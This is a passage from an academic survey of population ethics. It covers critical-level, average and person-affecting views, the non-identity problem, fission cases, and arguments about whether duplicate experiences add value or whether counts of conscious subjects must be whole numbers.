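| Great: Emile has a life worth 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Composite: 5 before the machine and 4 after it | 9 | 5 | 1 |

At setting 0 the person who comes out is still living Emile's life, and at setting 1,000 he isn't. If there is always a definite answer about whether he is, the life must change between two neighbouring settings. Composite then falls from the best of the three outcomes to the worst, although the two settings differ by only a few cells and faint memories. With a critical range from 0 to 4, Composite falls less far, from better than Great to neither better nor worse than Decent.

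An advocate could phase in the subtraction, taking off 0.004 at setting 1, 0.008 at setting 2, and so on up to 4. This removes the sudden fall, but it makes the value of creating someone depend on how closely that person resembles people who died long ago. Thornley imagines a scientist, Mina, who can create either a duplicate of Tutankhamun with a life worth 9 or an entirely new person with a life worth 10. At a critical level of 4, the new person's life adds 6, while the duplicate's life adds 9 minus whatever Mina should subtract for its newness. The duplicate is the better choice if that subtraction is less than 3. To work out the subtraction, Mina might need to know details about Tutankhamun such as whether he liked honey.

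A version of Egyptology recurs here, even though advocates of critical levels often recommend their views for avoiding it. They could reply that bringing someone back from the dead is better than creating a stranger. Thornley answers that resemblance would make the same difference even if both lives contained only mild, uniform pleasure and the duplicate had no projects to complete.

The best reply to both cases, which Thornley himself considers, is to treat lives like fires. If a fire goes out and someone lights another in the same place, the second is a new fire, however similar its flames are. Similarly, a life might continue only as long as enough of the same brain keeps working to support consciousness. On this view, Tutankhamun's duplicate has a new life, so Mina can ignore the pharaoh's tastes. Emile's life ends at the point where the machine destroys his capacity for consciousness,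 which is a more defensible point for a large difference in value.

This account has its own problem. If the brain and body of someone with a wonderful life worth 80 vanished for an instant 79 times and reappeared exactly as they were, the fire account would treat that life as 80 lives worth 1 each. At a critical level of 4, their value would be −240, which is lower than the −104 of one life of suffering worth −100. Even if such gaps never happen, severe brain injuries do. If an injury ended one life and began another, saving a patient for further years worth 3 would make the outcome worse.

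Continuity of the brain doesn't settle how to value fission either. Suppose a life divides repeatedly and each branch is worth 1. If we subtract 4 whenever one life becomes two, each division adds 2 in welfare but lowers the total by 2 overall. After enough divisions, the tree of happy people is worse than any given population of awful lives. Splitting the penalty equally between the two successors gives the same total.

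If we subtract nothing for fission, we get a new version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Compare one undivided life worth 100 with a person who divides ten times at the very start, leaving 1,024 branches worth 0.1 each. At a critical level of 4 the undivided life has a value of 96 and the branches have a value of 102.4 − 4 = 98.4. (Briggs and Nolan reach a related result from multiple occupancy.)

An advocate can answer that if fission never starts a new life, these 1,024 branches are a single life worth 102.4, which is far better than one barely worth living. Thornley finds this hard to believe, since the branches could be exactly like the people in Parfit's original case except in how they came to exist. On this view, you could also meet someone who was living your own life and could tell you what you had been doing lately.

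Thornley's argument shows that critical-level views have fewer advantages over the total view than they seem to, though they keep at least one. Where people come from births rather than brain surgery, they still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, unlike the total view. Thornley also offers a shorter argument for anyone who agrees with Parfit that questions about identity can be empty, with no answer to discover. We can't make one outcome better than another by stipulating an answer to an empty question. So if it is an empty question whether Tutankhamun's life has resumed, value can't depend on the answer.

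The choice of view affects practical decisions too. Thornley supposes that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century, and that otherwise 10¹⁶ people will live with an average welfare of 10. A donor can either cut the risk to 9.9 per cent or raise the average to 10.01. (He writes 9.99 per cent, but his calculation uses 9.9.) On the total view, cutting the risk has an expected value of 9.01 × 10¹⁶ and raising the average has one of 9.009 × 10¹⁶, so the donor should cut the risk. With a critical level of 4, the values are 5.406 × 10¹⁶ and 5.409 × 10¹⁶, so the donor should raise the average.

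### When a large population exists anyway

Tarsney and Thomas prove that when a large enough population will exist whatever we choose, the average view ranks our options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at the average welfare of that background population. The number of future people can therefore matter more on the average view than it seems to.

Suppose the background contains *N* people with an average welfare of *c*, and we can add a group of *n* people with total welfare *T*. The new average is

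(*T* + *cN*)/(*n* + *N*) = *c* + (*T* − *cn*)/(*n* + *N*)

The numerator of the last fraction is the critical-level value of the group. If *N* is much larger than any group we could add, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the group with the highest critical-level value produces the highest average. Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for number-dampened views, because those views behave like the average view in large populations.

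The effect can occur with quite a small background population. If the background's average welfare is 0, the critical-level view in question is the total view. With that average and a background of more than 8,900 people, adding a thousand people at 1 raises the average more than adding ten people at 90. If the background is instead 10,000 people at 5, adding ten people at −90 leaves an average of 4.91, while adding a thousand people at 1 leaves 4.64. So the average view avoids the Repugnant and Strong Sadistic Conclusions when it compares populations that exist alone, but it implies versions of both when those populations are added to a background. Tarsney and Thomas find these versions nearly as counterintuitive as the originals.

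They also think the actual background is enormous, conservatively estimating that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ people alive today. They describe a population only by how many individuals have each level of welfare, so future individuals can belong to the background even if our choices determine who they are, as long as those numbers stay the same. Most of the mammals in their estimate were small and died young, so their average welfare was probably close to zero, which would bring the average view close to the total view in practice.

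Tarsney and Thomas give an example in which 10¹⁰ people now live at an average welfare of 1, 10¹⁷ people will live at 2 unless a catastrophe prevents it, and the chance of catastrophe is one half. With no background population, the average view would justify each person now giving up only 0.000000002 units of welfare to reduce that chance by one in a billion. With a background population of 10¹³ people at an average of 0, the figure rises to 0.000004. With 10²⁰, it is about 0.02, the same as on the total view.

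A defender of the average view could leave out the background population by averaging only over people whom our choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that two people who accept this rule can then work against each other. Suppose Anna must create either a person with welfare 0, who will die before her sister chooses, or a person with welfare −1, who will live later. Her sister will then create either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

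If Anna chooses the person at 0, her sister will ignore him and create the one person at 6, leaving Anna with an average of 3. If Anna chooses the person at −1, her sister will create the three people at 5 to dilute the bad life, and the average will be 3.5, so Anna chooses the bad life. Both sisters would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 to this outcome, since it gives Anna an average of 3.75 and her sister an average of 5. The restricted rule also doesn't count every life alike, since it leaves people out of the average because of when they lived.

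## The view that only some people count

The restricted average leaves people out as a technical repair, but *person-affecting views* do so on principle. On these views, how much a person's welfare matters depends on when she exists or on which of the available outcomes contain her. Someone whose welfare counts differently for this reason is called an *extra* person.

Thornley introduces these views with a choice between two charities. If a donor gives $4,500 to the Against Malaria Foundation, it will save a child who then lives another 70 good years. If she gives it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative instead, it will raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If a surviving humanity would have a hundred quadrillion more good lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds ten lives, or 700 years, in expectation, so someone who counts every year alike should prefer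 it. Many people would object that the child already exists, whereas most of those who might benefit from the other gift don't exist and may never exist.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Two claims support this answer. The *Person-Affecting Restriction* is the claim that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person. *Existence Anticomparativism* is the claim that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If both claims are true, and a couple could have a happy child without affecting anyone else, having the child wouldn't make the outcome better, because it wouldn't be better for the child or for anyone else.

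John Broome defended the second claim by arguing that if existing were better for the child, then never existing would be worse for her, but nothing can be worse for someone who never exists. Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert argue that this reasoning fails. The first claim has a more directly moral appeal, because a couple who decide against having a child leave nobody who could complain. Critics of impersonal views add that these views treat people as mere containers, since welfare matters on these views regardless of who has it.

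The resulting attitude matches Jan Narveson's slogan, "We are in favor of making people happy ..." Researchers disagree about how widely people share it. Dean Spears reported in 2020 that nearly three-quarters of participants in an experiment saw a reason to create a person just because that person's life would be happy. Aaron (2022) argues in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* that confounding factors make the experiment invalid.

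Person-affecting views also avoid some unwelcome demands. If everyone on Earth is about to have a wonderful life, the total view can require them to accept lives barely worth living instead, provided this creates enough other people whose lives are also barely worth living. Thornley calls this case Repugnant Transition. It is arguably worse than the Repugnant Conclusion because particular people lose nearly everything.

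The total view can require the same sacrifice for a tiny chance of success. Suppose humanity will either die out in a century or last a billion years and contain 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. On the total view, the eight billion people now alive would have to give up almost everything good in their lives to raise the chance of the long future by about eight in a hundred million. (Thornley reports a figure ten times as large, but eight billion divided by 10¹⁷ gives this one.) On a person-affecting view, nearly all the beneficiaries are extra people, so the present generation may refuse the sacrifice.

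### Who is extra

Thornley sorts the views by whom they set apart.

| View | Extra people |
|---|---|
| Presentism | People who don't exist yet |
| Actualism | People who never exist in the actual world |
| Necessitarianism | People whose existence depends on the choice |
| Comparativism | People who exist in only one of the two outcomes we are comparing |
| Harm-minimisation | Relative to an alternative, people who exist in this outcome but not in that one |

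Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child, and their neighbours will have one next year either way. A presentist treats both children as extra, and a necessitarian only the couple's. An actualist treats the couple's child as extra only if they don't have her, so what the couple ought to do may depend on what they actually do.

Comparativism differs from necessitarianism when there are three options. Suppose the couple can choose between having no child, having a child who lives in poverty, and having the same child in comfort. The child's existence depends on their choice, so a necessitarian treats her as extra in every comparison. A comparativist counts her in full when comparing poverty with comfort, because she exists in both outcomes.

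Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* describes a harm-minimising view, on which we may choose an option only if no other does less total harm. An option harms a person only if she exists in its outcome, and the harm is the amount by which her welfare there falls below her *peak*. Her peak is her highest welfare in any available outcome, counting her welfare as zero wherever she doesn't exist. For example, if two people could have 10 each, or one could have 15 and the other 0, the first option harms one person by 5 and the second harms the other by 10, so we should choose the first.

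This rule treats happy and unhappy additions differently. If we never create a person whose life would be worth 5, we don't harm her, because she never exists to be worse off than she could have been. If we create a person whose life is worth −5, we harm her by 5, because she would otherwise have had zero. If we had to create both or neither, we would have to create neither. Many philosophers accept this *asymmetry*, on which bad lives count in full even when the people who live them are extra. Without it, it would be wrong to make even the smallest sacrifice to prevent the creation of a huge number of people in misery.

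Critics say that the asymmetry would make it wrong to continue the human race, since some of our descendants will have bad lives and the good lives of the others can't make up for them. Meacham replies that one natural way to deal with uncertainty is to assess harm by a person's expected welfare. By that measure, a couple don't harm their child by having her if she will probably be happy. This allows ordinary parents to have children, but it would also require a government that knew one in a million future citizens would live in agony to ignore what it knew about the group and consider each citizen's prospects separately.

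Person-affecting views also differ on what creating good lives can justify. Suppose we could create Vivianne, whose life would be wonderful, by lowering Nicholas's welfare from 100 to 99. *Hard* views forbid this however good her life would be. *Soft* views permit it if her life is good enough but never require it. *Very hard* views forbid creating Vivianne even when no existing person loses anything, if doing so would also create someone with a slightly bad life.

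Hard views can have startling implications. A referee for Thornley's paper imagined that the present generation will live wonderful lives, but that there will be no later generations unless one person endures the small pain of scratching his finger. If we consider only welfare, a hard view forbids him to scratch it, whereas a soft view lets him choose.

Whether someone counts as an extra person can also depend on tiny differences. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, discusses Broome's example of doctors who can save a premature baby by lowering her sibling's standard of living. In a variant, the baby is about to come into existence, but will do so only if her sibling's standard of living is lowered by the same amount. The two cases differ only in whether the baby lives for a very short time before the choice. Under presentism and necessitarianism, she counts in full in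 the first case but is extra in the second.

### The non-identity problem

In the next case, we have to create one of two people.

| | Create Healthy | Create Unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | Ω |
| Unhealthy | Ω | 1 |

Most people think we should create Healthy. But creating Unhealthy instead isn't worse for Unhealthy, whose life is just worth living, or for Healthy, if existing can't be better for a person than never existing. The two claims behind Narveson's slogan therefore imply that neither outcome is better. This is Parfit's non-identity problem, which has long been the best-known objection to person-affecting views.

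*Narrow* views accept the implication. They use strict identity to decide whether someone in one outcome also exists in another. Healthy and Unhealthy are different people, so both are extra and we may create either. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, lists eight works since 2009 that defend this verdict, including books and papers by David Heyd, David Boonin and Melinda Roberts. He therefore adds a third option to make trouble for them:

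| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ω |
| 2 | Ω | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

When only the first two options are available, narrow views permit both. If they still permit option 1 when the third is added, we may leave Amy at 1 when we could have raised her to 10 by adding another person with a good life. If they permit option 3, we may reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 to create Amy with a mediocre life, which even the total view forbids. If they permit only option 2, then adding an option that is itself wrong to choose has made option 1 wrong.

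Thornley compares this last result to an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter told him there was also cherry.

A defender could argue that option 1 harms Amy once option 3 is available, because she could then have been better off. But the remedy for this harm is to choose option 2, in which Amy doesn't exist. It is hard to believe that, for her own sake, we must not give Amy a life she would be glad to have.

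*Wide* views avoid the original problem by treating some non-identical people as *counterparts* across outcomes. Meacham's method for pairing people has four rules. First, each person has at most one counterpart in any other outcome, and no two people share one. Second, people who exist before the choice are paired with people exactly like them up to that time. Third, as many people as possible have counterparts. Fourth, if several pairings remain, we use one that assigns the option the least harm. Meacham calls these pairings *saturating*.

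The third rule pairs Unhealthy with Healthy. Unhealthy's peak is then 100, so creating Unhealthy does 99 units of harm and creating Healthy does none. The same rule explains what is wrong with the girl's choice in Parfit's example, where a fourteen-year-old has a child now although she could wait and give a different child a much better start. Most people first think that waiting would be better for "her child", and Meacham accepts this literally by pairing the two possible children.

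His view also has a welcome implication for large populations. Suppose we can create either ten people with welfare 90 or a thousand different people with welfare 1. Ten of the thousand have counterparts among the first ten. Each of these ten from the thousand falls 89 short of a peak of 90, so creating the thousand does 890 units of harm and is wrong.

But this success brings a problem like the one Thornley finds in narrow views. Meacham considers three outcomes: ten people at 10; twenty people, ten at 10 and ten at 5; and twenty people at 9. If only the first two are available, both are permissible. If all three are available, they involve 0, 40 and 10 units of harm respectively, so only the first is permissible. Adding the third outcome makes the second impermissible, even though the third is impermissible too.

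Meacham argues that this is a strength. When only two options are available, it seems that we may create the ten extra people at 5, that we must prefer twenty people at 9 to the unequal twenty, and that we must prefer ten people at 10 to twenty at 9. Given that some option is always permissible, accepting all three judgments requires letting whether an option is permissible depend on which others are available. Arrhenius's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to Meacham's view because the theorem assumes a ranking of populations that stays the same whatever the alternatives are. Anyone convinced by Meacham's argument should be less troubled by the example of Morgenbesser's pie.

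*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) extends the asymmetry to choices with uncertain results. According to Thornley, Thomas constructs four comparativist views, two of them wide, and the wide ones also pair as many people as possible. Thornley argues that wide views run into trouble when we make choices one after another, because whether we may have a child could depend on whether we could have had a happier one many years earlier, or on whether we pull one lever or two to carry out our plan.

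Wide views may not still count as person-affecting. They require creating Healthy, but if existing can't be better for Healthy than never existing, creating Healthy is better for nobody. Meacham allows that someone could reasonably call one version of his proposal only "person-affecting-ish".

### A problem with a fixed population

The restriction can fail even when the same people exist whatever we do. In *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, Nebel (2019) imagines identical twins, Cat and Dana. One will be a great philosopher and the other a great artist.

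| Outcome | Cat | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| C | Philosopher with asthma | Artist with asthma |
| C′ | Artist with asthma | Philosopher with asthma |
| D | Artist without asthma | Philosopher without asthma |

D is better than C′ for both twins. C and C′ seem equally good, since the twins just swap lives, so D is better than C. But suppose that neither career is better than the other, and that they differ too much for asthma to settle the comparison. Then D isn't better than C for Cat, who would be a healthy artist instead of an asthmatic philosopher, and it isn't better for Dana either, so D is better than C without being better for anyone.

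A defender can deny that C and C′ are equally good, which Nebel considers the least implausible response. But that means giving up a very weak form of the anonymity that impersonal views accept, in a case where no one is better off than anyone else and nobody's existence is at stake. A simpler response is to reject the restriction as a general principle and keep only the neutrality about creating happy people, since Narveson's slogan doesn't imply anything strange about the twins.

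### Which of Anna's successors is extra?

The views above depend on who exists in which outcome, which is not obvious in Thornley's fission case. Anna can have an undivided life worth 80 or, in Split A, an episode worth 70 followed by two life-branches worth 100 each. Thornley considers six answers to which successors are extra if we decide against the operation that would split her.

The table gives the sum of non-extra welfare on each answer, assuming a half-extra person's good life counts for half. It also covers Split C, where Anna has 10 before the operation and each successor has 60 after it. Without the operation, the sum is 80 on every answer.

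| Who is extra? | Split A | Split C |
|---|---|---|
| Both successors | 70 | 10 |
| Only Lefty | 170 | 70 |
| Only Righty | 170 | 70 |
| Each is half-extra | 170 | 70 |
| One of them, but it is indeterminate which | 170 | 70 |
| Neither | 270 | 130 |

If both successors are extra, hard views forbid Split A because Anna's own episode is worth 10 less than her undivided life. Meacham's rule forbids it if Anna, Lefty and Righty are three people. Anna is paired with herself and falls 10 short of her peak, while each successor has no counterpart without the operation and reaches a peak of 100.

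Yet Parfit's argument about double success implies that Split A is better for Anna, and Lefty and Righty also get wonderful lives. A hard view would then forbid an operation that is better for the one person who isn't extra and good for everybody else. Soft views permit the operation but also permit us to refuse it. Thornley thinks a view with any claim to be person-affecting would require us to go ahead.

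Treating only Lefty as extra, or only Righty, would be arbitrary, because the halves of Anna's brain could be alike in every relevant way, and so could the two people who wake up. Someone who believes that identity is a further fact might answer that one of them is Anna, although nobody can find out which. But since we couldn't act on a fact we can't discover, we would presumably have to treat each as having an even chance of being extra.

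Giving each successor half weight avoids the arbitrariness and handles Split A well. But it ranks Split C, with a sum of 70, below the undivided life worth 80. Thornley's earlier argument, which reaches Split C through an unequal division, implies that Split C is better for Anna. If so, hard views again forbid something better for her and very good for both successors.

This is the weakest part of the dilemma because it depends on the claim that smaller but more equal benefits to two successors are better for Anna. A defender can reject that claim and hold that Split C is worse for her. On the shared-out view of self-interest, Split C is worth 70 to her, as in the table. The defender can also avoid what equal sharing implies about two successors in pain. If bad lives count in full even when the people living them are extra, then they also count in full when those people are half-extra, so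 a second miserable successor lowers the sum.

But half weight gives bad results when successors are happy. As with equal sharing, adding Righty at 10 to Lefty at 90 lowers the sum by 40. A hard view would require the surgeons to drop the other half of Anna's brain, even though Righty would be glad to live and his existence would not make Lefty worse off.

### Repugnant Fission

Thornley's sixth answer is that neither successor is extra. Person-affecting views can then recommend both operations, and they count everything that is better for Anna. But each successor adds as much to the sum as a new person would on the total view.

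Suppose the world contains ten people at the start of their lives. If we leave them undivided, each will have a life worth 90. If we immediately divide each of them into a hundred people, each life-branch will be worth 1. Most of the person-affecting views that Thornley discusses add up non-extra welfare, which gives 900 without division and 1,000 with it, so if we must do what is best, we must divide them. Thornley calls this *Repugnant Fission*. The resulting world could be almost exactly like the one in Repugnant Transition, with many people whose lives are barely worth living.

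Other judgments about new people have similar counterparts. Person-affecting views usually imply that we should benefit an existing person rather than create a new one who would get the same welfare or slightly more. But suppose a surgeon can either relieve Bill's pain, which would make his life better by 50, or give Anna an additional successor with a life-branch worth 51. If successors aren't extra, the surgeon has to leave Bill in pain.

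If the present generation were like Thornley's amoeba-like people, 10¹⁷ wonderful life-branches might descend from it in the distant future, and those branches wouldn't be extra either. The present generation would then have to give up nearly everything for the same tiny increase in the chance of survival as on the total view.

A defender may blame the repugnant results on adding up welfare, on expected value, or on the rule that we must always do what is best. Thornley agrees that changing these rules could remove the results. But an impersonal view could make the same changes and avoid them in both the fission cases and the original ones. If letting people refuse very large sacrifices would excuse the amoebae, it would also excuse the rest of us on the total view. So the defender can't count avoiding these results as an advantage of treating some people as extra.

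She might instead claim that the fission cases are easier to accept. The amoebae would be making a sacrifice for people in whom they survive, and Repugnant Fission is better for each of the original ten if benefits to successors add up. Thornley admits that he has no argument about the amoebae and says only that the enormous sacrifice and tiny chance bother him just as much. He points out that each of the thousand people with mediocre lives in Repugnant Fission is continuous with somebody who would otherwise have had a wonderful life, whereas most of the people in Repugnant Transition would otherwise never have existed.

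This reply is in tension with Thornley's treatment of Split C. The thousand have more reason to regret the division only if gaining a hundred mediocre lives doesn't fully make up for losing one wonderful life. But Thornley notes that repeating his argument for Split C leads to the conclusion that, with enough successors, division is better for each original person. If Repugnant Fission still looks like a loss for the people who undergo it, that is some evidence against the argument, and so for giving each successor half weight. Thornley needs to show only that Repugnant Fission is about as hard to accept as Repugnant Transition, not that it is wrong. Even so, the more a defender relies on Repugnant Fission looking bad *for Anna*, the less reason the defender has to accept Thornley's objections to the defender's other options.

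### What a defender can keep

A defender could avoid this problem by adopting a different theory of who survives fission, accepting multiple occupancy and adding that both occupants would have existed even without the operation. Righty would then be worse off with a short, mediocre branch than with Anna's undivided life, which gives a person-affecting reason against some divisions. But suppose Anna's undivided life would be worth −100, and dividing her at once would give each successor a life worth −99. The operation would be better for both occupants, so the view would recommend it even though it would nearly double the total suffering.

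Barry Dainton holds that Anna, Lefty and Righty are the same person, who is in two places after the operation. On this view, neither successor would be extra, and the operation would add no one to the population. Thornley objects that harming Lefty to benefit Righty would then be no more serious than harming Anna on Monday to benefit her on Tuesday.

Kowalczyk argues that changing the theory of fission can't rescue the moral importance of identity. He considers the principle that it is bad when people bear burdens without receiving benefits that make up for them. Suppose Anna makes a sacrifice before the operation, and her sacrifice benefits Lefty afterwards.

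- If fission ends her life, she gets her reward only if the other half of her brain is never successfully transplanted. The other operation might take place on Mars, so we would have to go there to learn whether her sacrifice on Earth was a bad thing.
- If two people share her body all along, then whether one person or two are miserable today can depend on an operation that nobody has yet imagined.
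- If Lefty and Righty are one person, then whether Righty's later sacrifice for Lefty is compensated depends on the distant past. It is compensated if Righty has half of Anna's original brain, but not if that half was destroyed and a perfect replica appeared out of thin air.

Kowalczyk concludes that nothing morally important can depend on identity, because moral importance can't depend on such remote and unconnected facts. A comparativist may be less worried by this kind of dependence than most people, because she already thinks that how much someone's welfare matters can depend on outcomes that never happen. She may not mind if it also depends on a clinic on Mars.

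She can also accept Repugnant Fission and point out that nobody divides. Her view still treats the child with malaria differently from people who might live in a million years. But she can then no longer explain Repugnant Transition by saying that the new people are extra, since the fission version seems nearly as bad when nobody is extra. Our dislike of both probably comes more from trading very good lives for many poor ones. Her remaining support is the thought that a couple who have no children wrong nobody, which doesn't depend on the repugnance cases.

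Even without fission, the distant future might still matter on person-affecting views. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* discusses a version of utilitarianism on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist, and extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) takes up this discussion and suggests that technology might let existing people live for extremely long periods, or think so fast that they experience many more years in each calendar year. A presentist would then have to count those years in full, because they belong to people who are already alive.

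### If questions about identity are empty

Thornley's short argument against critical levels, which appeals to empty questions, also has a version against person-affecting views. He says he has some sympathy for this version but doesn't rely on it. On person-affecting views, what we ought to do can depend on whether someone exists now, actually exists, or exists in every available outcome. That can depend on whether she is identical with someone at another time or in another outcome. If questions of identity are empty, and what we ought to do can't depend on the answer to an empty question, then person-affecting views are false.

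The argument assumes a good deal about identity, so anyone who thinks there is a hidden fact about whether Anna wakes up as Lefty will reject it. Parfit's examples make it plausible that some questions about identity are empty, but most people think there is a real answer to whether the child who recovers from malaria is the child who caught it. If only questions about fission and similar cases are empty, the argument rules out giving moral weight to the answers in those cases, but it doesn't show that a person-affecting view is wrong about malaria.

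The premise about what we ought to do isn't obvious either. Nobody could have discovered which side of the road people ought to drive on before there was a rule, yet drivers now ought to follow the rule. But that rule matters because other drivers act on it. Merely deciding to call Lefty "Anna" wouldn't make his life go any better or worse, and it is hard to see how it could make his welfare count for more. Kowalczyk raises a different difficulty. Critics of Parfit doubt whether anyone can say what makes a fact "deep" without also classifying as shallow many facts that plainly matter. Kowalczyk tries to solve this problem by arguing that fission reveals a special kind of indeterminacy in identity, distinct from ordinary vagueness.

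A defender who grants that identity is empty could instead use continuity to determine who is extra. Surgeons can check whether half of Anna's brain is working in Lefty's head, and the people who wake up can describe what they remember. But Lefty and Righty are both fully continuous with Anna, so neither would be extra, and the defender would again have to decide what to say about Repugnant Fission.

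## Whether an exact duplicate adds value

Lefty and Righty have different experiences soon after they wake up, so if both have headaches, there are clearly two headaches. It is harder to count the headaches of the thousand Annas in their identical clinics. When one Anna has a headache they all do, and the headaches feel exactly alike, so there may be a thousand headaches or only one that occurs in a thousand heads. Even if there are a thousand, we can still ask whether each makes the world worse by as much as the first.

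### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines two brains that are identical down to the last atom. Either brain alone would produce a certain experience. *Duplication* is the thesis that together they produce two experiences that feel the same. *Unification* is the thesis that they produce one experience with two physical bases. Neither thesis settles whether there is one person or two, because one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share a single experience.

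Bostrom argues that the question matters for ethics, even though both sides agree about the physical facts. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. On Duplication, the copy adds a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to make it. On Unification, it adds no pain, so someone who cares only about pleasure and pain has no reason to object. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.

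Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite. If it is, random processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. On Unification, every possible human experience would then occur, so nobody could cause or prevent any of them. Bostrom thinks we should surely reject this conclusion, and so accept Duplication.

Marchal (2008), in *Re: Bostrom Paper*, a message to an online discussion list, calls this "wishful thinking" rather than an argument. He accepts Duplication himself, given Bostrom's physicalist assumptions, so he objects only to how Bostrom reaches it. The objection is fair. It would be very unwelcome if the universe made our efforts pointless, but that isn't evidence that it doesn't.

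Marchal doesn't apply the complaint to the brain in pain, but that argument has a similar weakness. Most people who object to copying the brain do so because they already think the copy would have its own pain. Someone who believes in Unification doesn't think so, and the objection gives her little reason to change her mind.

Duplication, the view that an exact duplicate of an experience counts as an additional experience, does less than Bostrom wants to preserve the difference our actions make. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, points out that in an infinite universe our actions plausibly have infinitely many good and bad effects, which ruins any decision theory that sums them. On Duplication, someone can cause a new pain, but if there are infinitely many pains already, one more doesn't change the total.

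Bostrom's better argument concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will read 3.1 degrees instead. On Duplication, if 2.7 is correct, the observers who read 2.7 vastly outnumber those who read 3.1, so our own reading is good evidence. On Unification, there is exactly one of each possible experience, and presumably as many possible experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, so our reading would be almost no evidence of the true temperature. Our reasons for thinking that the universe is infinite come from readings like these, so combining Unification with an infinite universe would undermine those reasons.

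Bostrom adds that Unification makes experience depend on remote events. On this view, your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34. A believer in Unification could answer that nobody's experience switches off. Your brain would still be one of the bases of an experience, and the only change would be whether other brains were also bases of it.

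Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical sensory inputs. Surgeons swap one small part at a time until all the matter has changed places. If you start as one of the brains, no single swap moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff seems to conclude that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two experiences throughout, one for each lump of brain matter, whether we say that the brains changed places or that they exchanged their matter.

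### Fractions of an experience

If copying a brain creates a second experience, that experience should appear at some point in the process. Bostrom looks for that point in a computer, assuming that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. He imagines slicing the machine in half by dividing every wire lengthwise. At first, the division is only an imaginary plane that runs along the middle of every wire and that no current happens to cross. Then he inserts a thin sheet of insulation along the plane. Finally, he pulls the halves apart and adjusts the power so that each runs as the original did.

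On Duplication, one stream of experience becomes two, and the second must appear when the insulation goes in. Imagining a plane between the halves changes nothing, and the halves are already independent by the time they move apart. Before the insulation went in, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around it through the lower half, but afterwards each half would carry on whatever happened to the other.

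One could also insulate the machine gradually, starting with a few components. Once a large enough part of the circuitry has an independent double, a fragment of the experience exists twice, and that fragment grows as more components are insulated. This is no stranger than one person having part of another person's experience.

Suppose each logic gate in an unreliable machine gives the right output with a probability of 99 per cent, and on one run every output happens to be correct. The machine then goes through exactly the same states as a reliable one. If we make the gates less and less reliable, their outputs eventually become pure chance, and a run in which they all happen to be correct mimics the program without running it. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability. He suggests that a machine between these extremes could produce a fraction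 of an experience, such as 0.85 of one.

A pain of this kind wouldn't feel any milder. There would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a toothache than when two people have the same toothache. If the full pain is worth −100, someone who adds up welfare would presumably count this one as −85. Bostrom also considers the view that it is indeterminate whether the machine is running the program, though he thinks fractions would then be a useful way to make our concept more precise. Rejecting Duplication wouldn't avoid the problem, because it arises for a single unreliable computer.

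Someone might still doubt that a pain matters less because some parts could have failed but didn't. They might have the same doubt about the sliced computer, where the insulation blocks only currents that were never going to flow. But a critic who thinks that only actual events matter to consciousness must then say when the second stream of consciousness begins. Imagining a plane dividing the computer can't start it, and it's hard to see how moving the two circuits apart could.

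### When there is no right number

Bostrom's fractions measure how much of one experience there is. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) instead ask how many subjects there are. They use "conscious subject" to mean a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as tasting a cake while feeling the warmth of one's tea.

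Schwitzgebel and Nelson adapt a case from Luke Roelofs, who imagines joining two conscious brains one nerve connection at a time until they form a single subject. There are four possibilities: the number of subjects never changes, there were never any subjects, the number changes suddenly, or it changes gradually. Schwitzgebel and Nelson leave the first two to philosophers who believe that practically everything is conscious or that nothing is. A sudden change would mean that one tiny connection made the difference between two subjects and one. They conclude that the number must sometimes be indeterminate or lie between whole numbers.

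In their own example, an artificial intelligence in orbit communicates with 200 robot bodies on a planet, each with its own processors. If the connections are dense enough, there is plausibly one subject with many bodies. If they are sparse, there are 200 or 201 subjects, depending on whether the orbiting system is conscious by itself. It would be misleading to say that a system about halfway between has 101 subjects, because that suggests something like 101 ordinary people.

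Many people find it inconceivable that something could be between one subject and two, since they can't imagine what being it would be like. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that this demand contradicts itself, because we would have to imagine the one thing it is like to be something that there isn't one thing it is like to be. Their reply removes an objection but doesn't prove that such cases are possible. Their positive argument depends on consciousness arising from physical processes that come in degrees. They admit that integrated information theory, which uses a mathematical measure of how unified a system is, always gives a whole number of subjects. They reject this feature because it lets minute differences in structure change the number of subjects enormously.

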